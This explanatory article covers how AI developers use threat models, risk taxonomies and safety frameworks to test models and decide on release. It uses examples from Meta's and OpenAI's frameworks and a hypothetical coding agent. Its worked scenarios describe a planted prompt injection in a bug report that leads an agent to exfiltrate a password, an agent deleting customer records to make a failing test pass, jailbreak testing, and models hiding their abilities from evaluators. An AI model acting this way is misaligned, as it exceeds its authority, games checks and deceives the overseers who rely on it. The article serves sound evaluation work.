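# How revisable threat models and risk taxonomies are used in AI safety evaluation

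## What threat models, risk taxonomies and safety frameworks are

The companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for dangerous abilities before release, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own tests. A single general-purpose model can draft a wedding speech, repair a bank's payment software and explain a virology paper, so nobody can test everything it might do. Evaluators therefore decide beforehand which harms to look for and how each might come about, and they record those decisions in a few standard forms.

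A risk taxonomy is an ordered list of kinds of risk or harm that defines what falls under each. A threat model describes how a harm could come about, including the actor or system involved, the steps, the capabilities needed and the safeguards in the way. A safety framework is a developer's published account of which severe risks it tracks, how it tests for them and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the threat models common among major developers include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself.

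### Hazard, harm and risk

The basic terms come from safety engineering, where the usual reference is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. If the hazard is a frayed cable and the harm is an electric shock, the risk depends on how bad the shock would be, how many people handle the cable, how often it is live and whether they can let go in time.

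Some industries quantify risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the US aviation rule that a failure which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, gives an AI example in which the hazard is a language model whose output encodes bias against some groups. Khlaaf rates its severity as critical and its likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten, figures she offers only as an illustration.

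AI documents often do not distinguish hazards from harms. Microsoft's *Types of harm*, a checklist for product teams, lists "Inadequate fail-safes" in its "Harm" column. The example given is an automatic door that could trap a person during an emergency evacuation because it fails to detect their wheelchair and has no accessible override button. In ISO/IEC terms, the missing button belongs with the hazard, and the harm is the injury that the trapped person may suffer. A team can estimate how severe an injury would be, but "inadequate fail-safes" has no severity of its own, since the entry would be the same for a cat flap as for a fire exit. *List of Harms*, which adapts Microsoft's tables for machine learning, has separate columns for the two, with "Inadequate testing" under "Hazard" and "Injury" under "Harm".

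In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) picked out the Microsoft entry and several others, including a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that counts security breaches as a type of harm. Their own definitions also depart from ISO/IEC usage. They define risks as negative impacts that "will occur" and harms as damage that has already occurred, whereas a risk in the ISO/IEC sense may never materialise. The terms are also ambiguous in French, where *risque* also means hazard, according to a note in Electropedia (2013), the IEC's online vocabulary.

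There is also disagreement about how much should count as harm. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) goes beyond health, property and the environment to include any "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties", and has annotators mark each harm as actual or potential. The OECD makes the same distinction, calling actual harms "AI incidents" and potential ones "AI hazards". In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has spread outward, to systemic injustice and existential risk, and downward, to milder harms such as damage to mental wellbeing. They take no position on whether this is progress overall. When definitions differ this much, two teams can both say they test for safety but run very few of the same tests.

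### A coding agent, from list to decision

Suppose a software company uses a coding agent to work on its products. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and pursues a goal with little or no human oversight. This one can run programs, open network connections and read all the company's files, including one that holds the password to the customer database. It also reads bug reports, which outsiders can file.

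The company's risk taxonomy has an entry called "disclosure of confidential data", which covers any case where the system passes private data to someone with no right to it. The entry makes someone responsible for that risk, and the threat model describes how the disclosure could happen. For example, an outsider writes a bug report with hidden instructions. The agent reads the report, takes the instructions for part of its task, opens the password file and sends the contents to the outsider's server. To do this, the agent must be able to find the file and carry out the steps without help, and the data must get past a network filter that blocks unfamiliar addresses. A specific path like this, from an AI system's behaviour or use to a harm, is called a risk scenario, and a threat model usually contains several.

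The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes how analysts currently identify paths from AI to harm in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Some start with a catastrophe and work back to what AI could contribute, while others start with what a model can do and work forward to possible misuse or accidents. The Forum recommends doing both. Analysts then use forecasts, expert surveys and tabletop exercises to fill in the detail.

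The company's evaluators use the written scenario to build a test environment. It has a copy of the file store containing a fake password, bug reports with planted instructions, and a server to receive whatever the agent sends. The evaluators run the agent 200 times with the filter off, and the password reaches the server in 40 runs.

Whether 40 is too many depends on what the company committed to beforehand. A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in a framework, at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. This company's threshold is the ability to find a password and get it out of the network without human help, and the agent has crossed it. The company switches the filter on, requires a person to approve every new outside address, and repeats the 200 runs. This time no password gets out, and the company releases the agent to its programmers on condition that both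 safeguards stay in place. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same sequence in real frameworks, with one threshold for the dangerous ability and another for whether the safeguards make release or further training acceptable. People in the field call this an "if-then" structure.

The number 40 measures what the agent can do when somebody attacks it. It does not measure how often attacks will happen or what the customers would lose. Ziosi and colleagues criticise frontier AI in general for using capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, whereas aviation and nuclear power state the likelihood and severity of harm directly. The defence is that AI's history is too short to supply such figures. The Forum concedes that estimates in AI are mostly qualitative and that any numbers often come from expert judgement.

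Evaluators cannot test every scenario this directly. For example, they cannot let a model help someone build a real biological weapon. They instead use a proxy evaluation, a test whose result stands in for a dangerous ability they cannot measure directly, such as a written exam on laboratory methods. They often want to estimate uplift, which is how much the AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools that person already has. Red teaming is an attempt by testers to make a system, a safeguard or an argument fail. In the password example, a red team would try to get the password past the filter.

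The company can set out its grounds for release as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, which here is repairing code in this one file store. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence, such as that the filter stops unknown addresses and that the approvers read what they approve. A reviewer may raise a defeater, a specific reason for doubt that the company must then answer, such as a suspicion that the approvers click "yes" out of habit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes safety engineering as a process in which engineers first identify the hazards, then assess and control the risks, set an acceptable level of risk, and include all of this in the argument. An argument made in that order will not cover hazards that the engineers failed to identify at the start.

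The first AI safety frameworks appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. By June 2025 more than a dozen developers had followed, after commitments that companies made around the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum considers such frameworks most useful for risks that AI makes materially worse, that could do severe damage on a large scale, that have a credible path to harm, and that might happen too fast to reverse. It finds growing agreement on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires providers always to assess four risks. Three of them roughly match the Forum's domains,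 and the fourth, harmful manipulation, is not on the Forum's list.

### Where the tools come from

Threat modelling came to AI from computer security and national security, while hazard analysis and safety cases came from engineering. In one standard engineering method, the hazard and operability study, engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each design parameter, then ask what could cause each deviation and what would follow. Harm taxonomies grew largely out of AI ethics, and partly out of content policy, meaning companies' rules on what people may post or request. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) names a 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind as one of the most widely used. Its six groups include misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. These traditions have since mixed, and Microsoft, for example, recommends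 "harms modeling" to its product teams as a practice similar to security threat modelling.

Khlaaf objects that the borrowed tools were designed for other purposes. Security protects a system from its surroundings, while safety protects the surroundings from the system, so a method built for security may be poor at finding the harm a model does to others. She makes a similar objection to failure mode and effects analysis, which examines a machine part by part. It suits hardware, where parts fail at random and at measurable rates, but software fails systematically, because of its design. In security, "red teaming" means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond, but in AI the term came to mean probing a model for harmful output.

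The coding agent example gives some support to Khlaaf's first point. Suppose a programmer tells the agent to make a failing software test pass, and the agent, with no attacker involved, finds the password by itself, logs in to the live customer database and deletes the records that cause the failure. An analyst who begins by asking who the attacker is would miss this scenario. However, the Frontier Model Forum points out that misuse is a larger part of the problem in frontier AI than in aviation, and a security method is the natural choice for misuse. Khlaaf also accepts that a threat can be one type of hazard, so a safety assessment can include a threat model. In practice, AI developers have stretched the term "threat model", so that the "threat" may be the AI system itself. The Forum defines threat modelling by what "threat actors" might do, but its account also covers harm that a model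 causes inadvertently.

### Changing an estimate and changing the model

Evaluators often revise threat models, and the revisions differ in depth. A parameter update changes an estimate but keeps the threat model's scenarios and assumptions. For example, when the coding agent's developer releases a new version, the evaluators repeat their 200 runs with the filter off, find that the password leaks in 10 runs instead of 40, and enter the new figure. A structural revision adds a scenario, drops an assumption or redraws a category. If the evaluators learn about the deleted customer records, they have to drop the assumption that trouble starts with an outsider, add the new scenario and build a test without an attacker.

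Updating the threat model's parameters would not have revealed the missing scenario. The bug-report test gives no information about deleted records, whether the password leaks in 10 runs or in 40. A scenario that the threat model omits adds nothing to its estimate of total risk, however likely that scenario is.

The border between the two is not always obvious. Developers judge added risk against a baseline, and the Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that their baselines differed. Anthropic fixed its baseline at 2023 for its assessment of models before safeguards, while Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, beyond what existing tools and other companies' models already made possible. Switching from a fixed baseline to a moving one would be a structural revision because it would replace an assumption about what counts as added risk, even though it would keep every scenario and might look like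 a change to a number. The switch could matter a good deal. The Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk, none crosses a threshold by itself, and the total keeps growing.

The same report describes frameworks as iterative, with developers free to add or amend risks as their understanding improves. This freedom is of limited use if developers can't tell when a revision is needed. ISO/IEC define "safe" as protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm, so a product can meet the definition and still contain an unrecognised hazard. Taxonomies can make the problem worse. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning from Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett that a taxonomy without empirical data behind it may give a misleading sense of completeness. People can also stop looking further when they mistake a label for an explanation.

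Evaluators need a framework to decide what to test. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has so many possible applications that evaluating its risk is intractable until somebody defines the conditions of its use. But most of the evidence evaluators then collect concerns what the framework already lists, so they also need a way to find out when the framework is wrong.

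## How a threat model becomes a test and a release decision

The coding agent's evaluators could stage their whole scenario. For severe harms, evaluators have to rely on proxy evaluations, so they need a longer argument to reach a release decision. They start with a severe outcome and a scenario that leads to it. Next they identify the step that now stops attackers and the ability that would get them past it. They then test for that ability, set a threshold, and choose safeguards before making the decision. A mistake early on, such as picking the wrong step, makes the later work misleading even if they run every test perfectly.

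### From a severe outcome to a test

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version (2026), covers most of this sequence. Meta starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent because it expects these to change less than the abilities of any particular model. An outcome has to meet four criteria, which are close to the four features the Frontier Model Forum looks for in a risk. But besides a credible path to the harm, Meta requires that it can simulate at least one scenario along that path. It therefore sets no threshold for a harm it can't yet test, however grave, though it keeps a separate list of "emerging" outcomes, such as an AI system directing a swarm of drones to injure people.

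One of Meta's outcomes, Cyber 1, is that AI substantially lowers the barrier to, or the cost of, a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the matching scenario, a model helps an attacker break into an organisation whose defences are typical of its kind. The attacker then moves through the network and steals valuable secrets or holds the systems to ransom, using much less money or time than they would need without frontier AI. Meta has already rewritten this outcome, so its outcomes are less stable than it hopes. The earlier wording, reproduced in the Frontier Model Forum's report on cyber risks, required a fully automated attack on a company with best-practice security.

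Security analysts map an attack as a sequence of steps, called a kill chain, and then look for the bottleneck, the step where most attackers now fail or give up. The Forum advises developers to concentrate safeguards on the stages where AI help would be necessary or a large advantage. The bottleneck depends on the attacker. A novice may not know how to begin, while an experienced gang may know every step but lack the staff to attack a hundred companies at once. According to the Forum, most frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for how skilled and well-funded groups might use AI, although such groups could do the most harm.

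Suppose the analysts decide that attackers in Cyber 1 usually get stuck after entering the first computer, because finding a way through an unfamiliar network takes an expert's time. A model would remove this bottleneck if it could map a complex network and find workable routes much faster than a professional. Meta lists this ability among the "enabling capabilities" for the scenario, along with writing personalised phishing messages on a massive scale and making malware that common detection tools miss.

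A threat model can also lead a developer not to test for a risk. Meta considers access to materials, rather than expert knowledge, the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon, and it is still discussing with specialists whether and how to test models for nuclear risk. If Meta is wrong about the main obstacle and doesn't test, it will have no test results that could reveal the mistake.

For Cyber 1, Meta begins with cheap proxies called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. The simple ones have a single target and few defences. Meta scores them by "pass@10", the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

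pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model that scores below 75% in every category is rated "moderate or lower", and the cyber testing for this scenario can stop there. The threshold is easier to reach than it looks because the model gets ten attempts at each challenge, so a model that succeeds in only 13% of its attempts reaches 75%. Allowing ten attempts is appropriate because a real attacker can also try ten times.

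A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional rating of "high", and Meta holds back the release while it runs harder tests. In these tests, the model must break into a network of several machines with standard defences, gain more privileges, move between machines and reach its objective. Meta also tests whether the model can automate any single step that its analysts have identified as a bottleneck. For example, completing an attack on one of the hardest test networks in at most ten attempts, without setting off an alarm, would confirm the "high" rating.

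The ratings are thresholds, and the Forum distinguishes four ways to set one. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold is a likelihood or severity of harm, which is what people care about but is hard to estimate. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two and the most common choice. Meta uses outcome thresholds, which tie a rating to a model's part in a harmful scenario. A model is "high" if its release could substantially contribute to such a scenario. It is "critical" if further development could contribute that much even without a release, or if a release could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk.

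Meta may release a "high"-risk model only with safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". For cyber risks, these include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking users' identities and limiting the rate of requests. Meta then repeats its tests with the safeguards on. The testers act as a competent attacker with whatever access the release would give. If the public will reach the model only through Meta's own service, the testers try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. If Meta plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, the testers also try retraining the model. Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk then asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the release.

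### What a test result can show

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because it refused, ran out of time or didn't have a tool it needed. To avoid mistaking these other causes for inability, evaluators try to get the best performance they can out of the model, which is called elicitation. Meta's evaluators may use a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, train it further on relevant material, give it suitable software, and let it generate a lot of text as it reasons and acts. They also check the records of failed attempts for easily fixed faults.

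Meta says this testing aims to establish an "upper bound" on risk before safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the abilities that may emerge in real use, because the tools and techniques that people build around a model keep improving. OpenAI's reading is the right one for any single result. If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into that network, but a failure shows only that the evaluators couldn't get it to do so with the tools and time they had. An upper bound is a reasonable aim, but evaluators can't tell from the test whether they reached it.

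OpenAI also warns that a low score on some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. This is because a simple test measures something necessary for the dangerous ability but not sufficient for it. A model that can't break into one poorly defended machine presumably can't take over a defended corporate network, but a model that can break into the machine may still fail on the network, which has alarms, staff and many more ways to fail.

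To rule out a threshold, evaluators need to know that the model cannot do the easy task, but elicitation only shows that it did not. A low score is therefore only as reassuring as the elicitation was thorough. A score of 10% is more reassuring than one of 74%, which better tools might raise past the cutoff. This is a reason to use safety margins, as OpenAI does, and to repeat the tests.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one because the company was "unable to rule out" that it had, even with no direct evidence. Compared with waiting for proof, this approach makes a company less likely to leave a dangerous model without adequate protection but more likely to restrict a harmless one unnecessarily.

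### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in August 2026 about GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. Its Preparedness Framework has two levels for dangerous cyber ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

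On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the cyber capabilities of its model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal test results and the views of experts. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. The company began to move work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted network access, monitored the model's reasoning and actions, and paused any internal work that didn't yet meet the new rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made clear that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI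 still wrote only of "preliminary evidence".

*Path to Astra* (2026) made the formal designation on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. But Astra's training data might have included the solutions, so the score might partly measure memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became known between June and August 2026, all in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these as well, using much less text, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

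This evidence is much closer to the threshold than a capture-the-flag score, because Astra attacked real, well-defended software. Deciding that it met the Critical threshold still took judgement. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems and "all severity levels", while the published account describes success against a handful of products and doesn't explain how many would be enough. This vagueness did little harm here because OpenAI chose the stricter level, but in another case a company could use it to justify a looser one.

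If OpenAI had waited for the designation instead of making the August decision, it would have spent another 25 days using controls meant for a less capable model.

OpenAI could release a model rated Critical if it judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it concluded that they did for Astra. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI used automatic filters and account monitoring as backup. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also stop some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the Critical level.

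*Path to Astra* gives no required refusal rate. Readers can see that the safeguards improved, but they can't tell whether 91.5% was well above the requirement or just below it.

### Adding up the risk

Ability is only one part of risk. A simple estimate of the total multiplies three quantities for each scenario and adds up the results:

R = sum over listed scenarios of (attempts per year × chance of success × severity)

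Severity can be measured in any unit, such as millions of dollars of damage, as long as every scenario uses the same one. R is then the expected harm per year.

Developers don't publish such a calculation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a product of severity and probability, and none published severity or probability scores for its risk models. OpenAI has since written that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for several kinds of risk, but its published tiers describe abilities. The calculation still helps show what a test contributes.

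Most capability tests bear on an attack's chance of success, but AI can also change the number of attempts and the severity of the harm. A model could increase attempts by letting thousands of novices try an attack they would never have tried before, or increase severity by helping one capable group hit a bigger target. The Forum lists as an open question how to define uplift that accumulates over many novices, as opposed to uplift that lets one actor do large-scale damage. Few companies seem to track the outside world closely enough to estimate these quantities. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on monitoring changes such as attackers' growing skills.

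In an invented case with two listed scenarios, A and B, the developer adds a filter against B, tests it, and finds that the chance of success has fallen from 0.05 to 0.02.

| Scenario | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Severity | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 10 |
| B before the filter | 2 | 0.05 | 200 | 20 |
| B with the filter | 2 | 0.02 | 200 | 8 |

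The estimate falls from 30 to 18, a drop of 40%. But if another scenario, C, which nobody listed, adds 50, the true figure was 80 and is now 68, a drop of only 15%. If the developer had promised to release the model only when R was below 20, it would now release it with a true risk of 68, more than three times the limit.

The test could not have revealed this. Write *p* for B's chance of success. B then contributes 2 × *p* × 200, or 400*p*, which gives

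estimated risk = 10 + 400*p*

true risk = 60 + 400*p*

The gap is 50 for every value of *p*. Even with a perfect filter, where *p* is zero, the estimate would be 10 and the true risk 60. The evaluators would measure the same success rate for B whether or not C existed, just as the bug-report test gave no information about the deleted customer records.

An evaluator who reads the full record of a test might notice the model doing something that fits no listed scenario, which the score alone would not show. The filter could also push the attackers it stops toward C. The true risk would then fall by less than 12, and might even rise, while the estimate would still show the full improvement.

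It therefore takes a separate effort to find C, and Stelling and colleagues found almost no commitments to make that effort. All twelve frameworks scored between 0 and 10% on processes for identifying new kinds of risk. They scored an earlier version of Meta's framework; in the current version, Meta plans periodic workshops to look for new outcomes and scenarios, and it concedes that there is "always a potential for 'unknown unknowns'".

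### Where the chain breaks

The process fails at its first step when the threat model omits a scenario, but the test or the release decision can also fail for scenarios the threat model includes.

Proxies can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. According to the Forum, capture-the-flag exercises specify exactly what to look for, which a real attacker may have to work out. Cyber ranges, which are more elaborate test networks, may have no defenders, and benchmark questions may appear in training data. All of these can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Poor elicitation makes it look less dangerous. So would the model hiding its abilities during testing, a possibility the Forum wants future methods to address. When the direction of the error is unknown, a fixed safety margin can't correct for it.

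A proxy may also miss part of the scenario. Meta lists mass phishing as something that could enable Cyber 1, but its examples of simple challenges are breaking into a single vulnerable machine and solving a self-contained puzzle. A model could be poor at both and still write excellent phishing messages. If all the simple challenges are of this sort, Meta would rate the model "moderate or lower" and skip the harder tests, ruling out a threshold based on skills the attack didn't need.

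The Forum recommends that developers combine several kinds of evidence, though it admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. A controlled trial, for example, measures uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools, as researchers have done for laboratory biology. Even a good trial needs a clear threshold. Many thresholds depend on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Forum accepts that developers have to decide for themselves what these mean. Suppose 20% of novices complete a task with a search engine and 30% with the model. One company could call the difference meaningful and another could call it minor without either breaking its own rules. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for risk.

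One argument for leaving room for judgement is that a rigid number attached to a weak proxy could force a bad decision. OpenAI bases its decisions on the "totality of available evidence", including how sound each evaluation was. Meta's 75% is precise, but choosing 75 rather than 60 or 90 is also a judgement.

A measurable standard lets outsiders dispute whether a company's safeguards are strict enough. Stelling and colleagues found no company that set one for its safeguards against misuse. The current version of Meta's framework gives one, as an illustration, for a set of questions related to biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical adversarial attacks. A model could therefore meet the second threshold while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack. Meta may raise these figures for more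 capable models. It gives no such figure for cyber risks.

Outsiders have much less information with which to challenge the scenarios. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios and the full list of abilities they require, and says it is still working out how to balance transparency and security. A complete scenario would show an attacker which step to ask a model for help with. Companies also remove trade secrets from what they publish. OpenAI points out that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can study that scenario fully in the open. Tests can also lose their value once they are widely known. Meta keeps some of its evaluations from its own training teams so that they don't end up training the model to do well on those tests.

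The drawback is that people outside the company can't check whether its analysts chose the right bottleneck, and every later step depends on that choice. Some disclosure seems possible. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published concrete scenarios or causal pathways, and they considered xAI's five-step outline of how AI could help design a biological or chemical weapon the best current practice. Their scores measure what companies commit to in writing, so some may do more in private. Meta brings in outside experts "where appropriate", but it decides when that is and whom to ask. OpenAI said in August that it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's abilities. Such testers can confirm whether a model performs a given step, but they can't tell whether that step is the bottleneck unless they also see the scenario.

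## How a risk taxonomy decides what is tested, and how its gaps are measured

Analysts can write a scenario only for a harm that somebody has thought of, and they often look for harms in published taxonomies. These taxonomies differ a good deal. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) traces them to academic research, government policy and industry practice, and notes that they may sort risks by subject, cause or consequence. A harm may be missing from a taxonomy because it was absent from the compilers' sources or because it fit none of their categories.

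### Where the categories come from

For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China and 16 policies from nine AI developers, line by line, and listed every risk named in them. They sorted the resulting 314 specific risks into 45 groups, 16 larger groups and four main headings. Some entries come from very few documents. For example, Google's rules for its Gemma models were the only developer policy to mention the use of AI in accounting and government services. Other entries reflect what a government dislikes. Chinese regulators push companies to avoid topics such as "undermining national unity", a practice Zeng and colleagues describe as censorship.

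The list leaves out safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it was meant to cover uses that companies legally prohibit and that can be compared with government bans. A list made this way covers what users might ask for better than what an AI system might do by itself. Only 6 of the 13 sets of company policies discussed unsafe autonomous operation, while more than 10 discussed each of the main types of attack on computer systems. The list also predates the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice.

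The MIT AI Risk Repository, by Peter Slattery and colleagues, compiles risks from other people's taxonomies. The first version, in 2024, had 777 risks from 43 taxonomies, and *The AI Model Risk Catalog* counted 967 in 2025. Slattery and colleagues sort these into seven domains, which they adapted from DeepMind's six groups by adding "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The repository can list a risk several times if several papers describe it, so the total partly reflects how much researchers write about a subject. A list compiled from the literature is also limited to the risks the literature covers, as La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*.

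MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes benchmarks, wrote its hazard list for testing chatbots. Version 0.5 of its safety benchmark, released in April 2024, defined 13 hazard categories. The first full version, AILuminate, followed in December 2024 with 12, including violent crime, hate, defamation and indiscriminate weapons. Each category needs its own prompts and a rule that graders can apply, which is a reason to keep the list short.

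Other compilers start from harm that has already happened. Incident databases collect real cases, but only those that somebody noticed and reported. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) draws on Reddit posts by people affected. The researchers collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about AI harms. The model then extracted short descriptions of the harms, merged similar ones and arranged them in 12 categories with 47 subcategories. In one post, a user reported that an agent had deleted their entire home directory, which is similar to the deleted customer records in the coding agent example. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and over 70% of the posts concern harm to the person writing. The largest category, with 45% of posts, is user frustration.

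La Malfa and colleagues wanted to find risks before they caused harm. They had a language model describe what could go wrong if an AI agent did or helped with each of 2,078 job tasks from a US government database. They combined the resulting 8,356 scenarios with 222 workplace incidents and 11 documented failures of AI agents, and used them all to extend an existing taxonomy to 15 categories.

The real cases and the imagined scenarios gave different results. More than a fifth of the imagined scenarios concerned workers losing their skills or no longer checking the agent's work, gradual harms that incident databases tend to miss. But one of the 15 categories, geopolitical and security risks, came entirely from the real cases and included none of the 8,356 imagined scenarios, probably because the model handled one office task at a time. When 45 workers rated a sample of the imagined scenarios,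 they found them plausible (4.03 out of 5) but only moderately original (2.96).

### From a category to a score

Suppose a taxonomy has a category for advice in heavily regulated industries. Test writers write prompts that fit the category's definition, such as a question from a user who wants to stop taking prescribed heart medicine. The AI system answers each prompt, and a grader, either a person or another AI model with written instructions, decides whether the answer is acceptable. If 45 of 50 answers are acceptable, the system scores 90% in that category. The benchmark's overall score is often an average across categories. One benchmark built on the AIR 2024 taxonomy has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 for each of the taxonomy's 314 risks.

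A harm with no category gets no prompts, so it can't lower the score, just as the unlisted scenario C couldn't raise the estimate of total risk. Even a harm with a category may not be tested, since MLCommons' version 0.5 listed 13 hazards but had tests for only seven.

Even where a score exists, it may say little about risk. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they chose. Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for how often people make each kind of request:

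calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using refusal rates for AIR 2024 categories and a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of the self-harm prompts, and such requests make up about 0.05% of real ones, which gives roughly 1 unrefused request in 100,000. It refused 84.8% of the prompts for sexual content, which makes up 5.93% of real requests. By the formula, that is about 9 unrefused requests in 1,000, or some 800 times as many. (The paper's own table has a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

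The adjustment counts every answer the model doesn't refuse as harmful, and it doesn't account for how severe the harm is. One answer that helps a person hurt themselves may matter more than hundreds of erotic stories.

### What published benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues also sorted the 210 benchmarks by how much people already knew about the risks each one tests for. They used a risk-management grid, often named after Donald Rumsfeld, that separates being aware of a risk from understanding it.

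| Group | Meaning | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Verified risks with triggers fixed in advance | A set list of jailbreak prompts | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Expected behaviour that nobody fully understands yet | A program that searches for new jailbreaks | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented in other research but rarely tested as safety risks | Worse performance on data unlike the training data | 5 |
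| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | Herding among interacting AI agents | 2 |

So 81% of the benchmarks test for risks that people had already identified and knew how to trigger. Benchmarks are partly meant to do this, since a fixed set of prompts lets people compare systems. The figure would be less worrying if evaluators did enough open-ended searching elsewhere, such as in red teaming, but the review counted published benchmarks and doesn't show how much of that searching they do. It also gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every developer uses.

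The last group is hard to define because herding among agents becomes a known risk once researchers have discovered it and written a test for it. The two benchmarks belong in the group because of how researchers found the behaviour, and a later benchmark that repeated the same test would presumably count as a known known. The small number of benchmarks in the group therefore reflects how seldom designers look for surprises more than how many surprises remain.

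The five "unknown knowns" may be the easiest gaps to close because the research already exists. Machine learning specialists have long known that models do worse on unfamiliar data, and a safety team could borrow their tests. Yu and colleagues also recommend that every benchmark list the risks it leaves out. They count 72 of the 210 benchmarks as already doing something similar, but it is unclear from the paper's wording whether those 72 state what they omit or only what they cover.

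### Comparing one list with another

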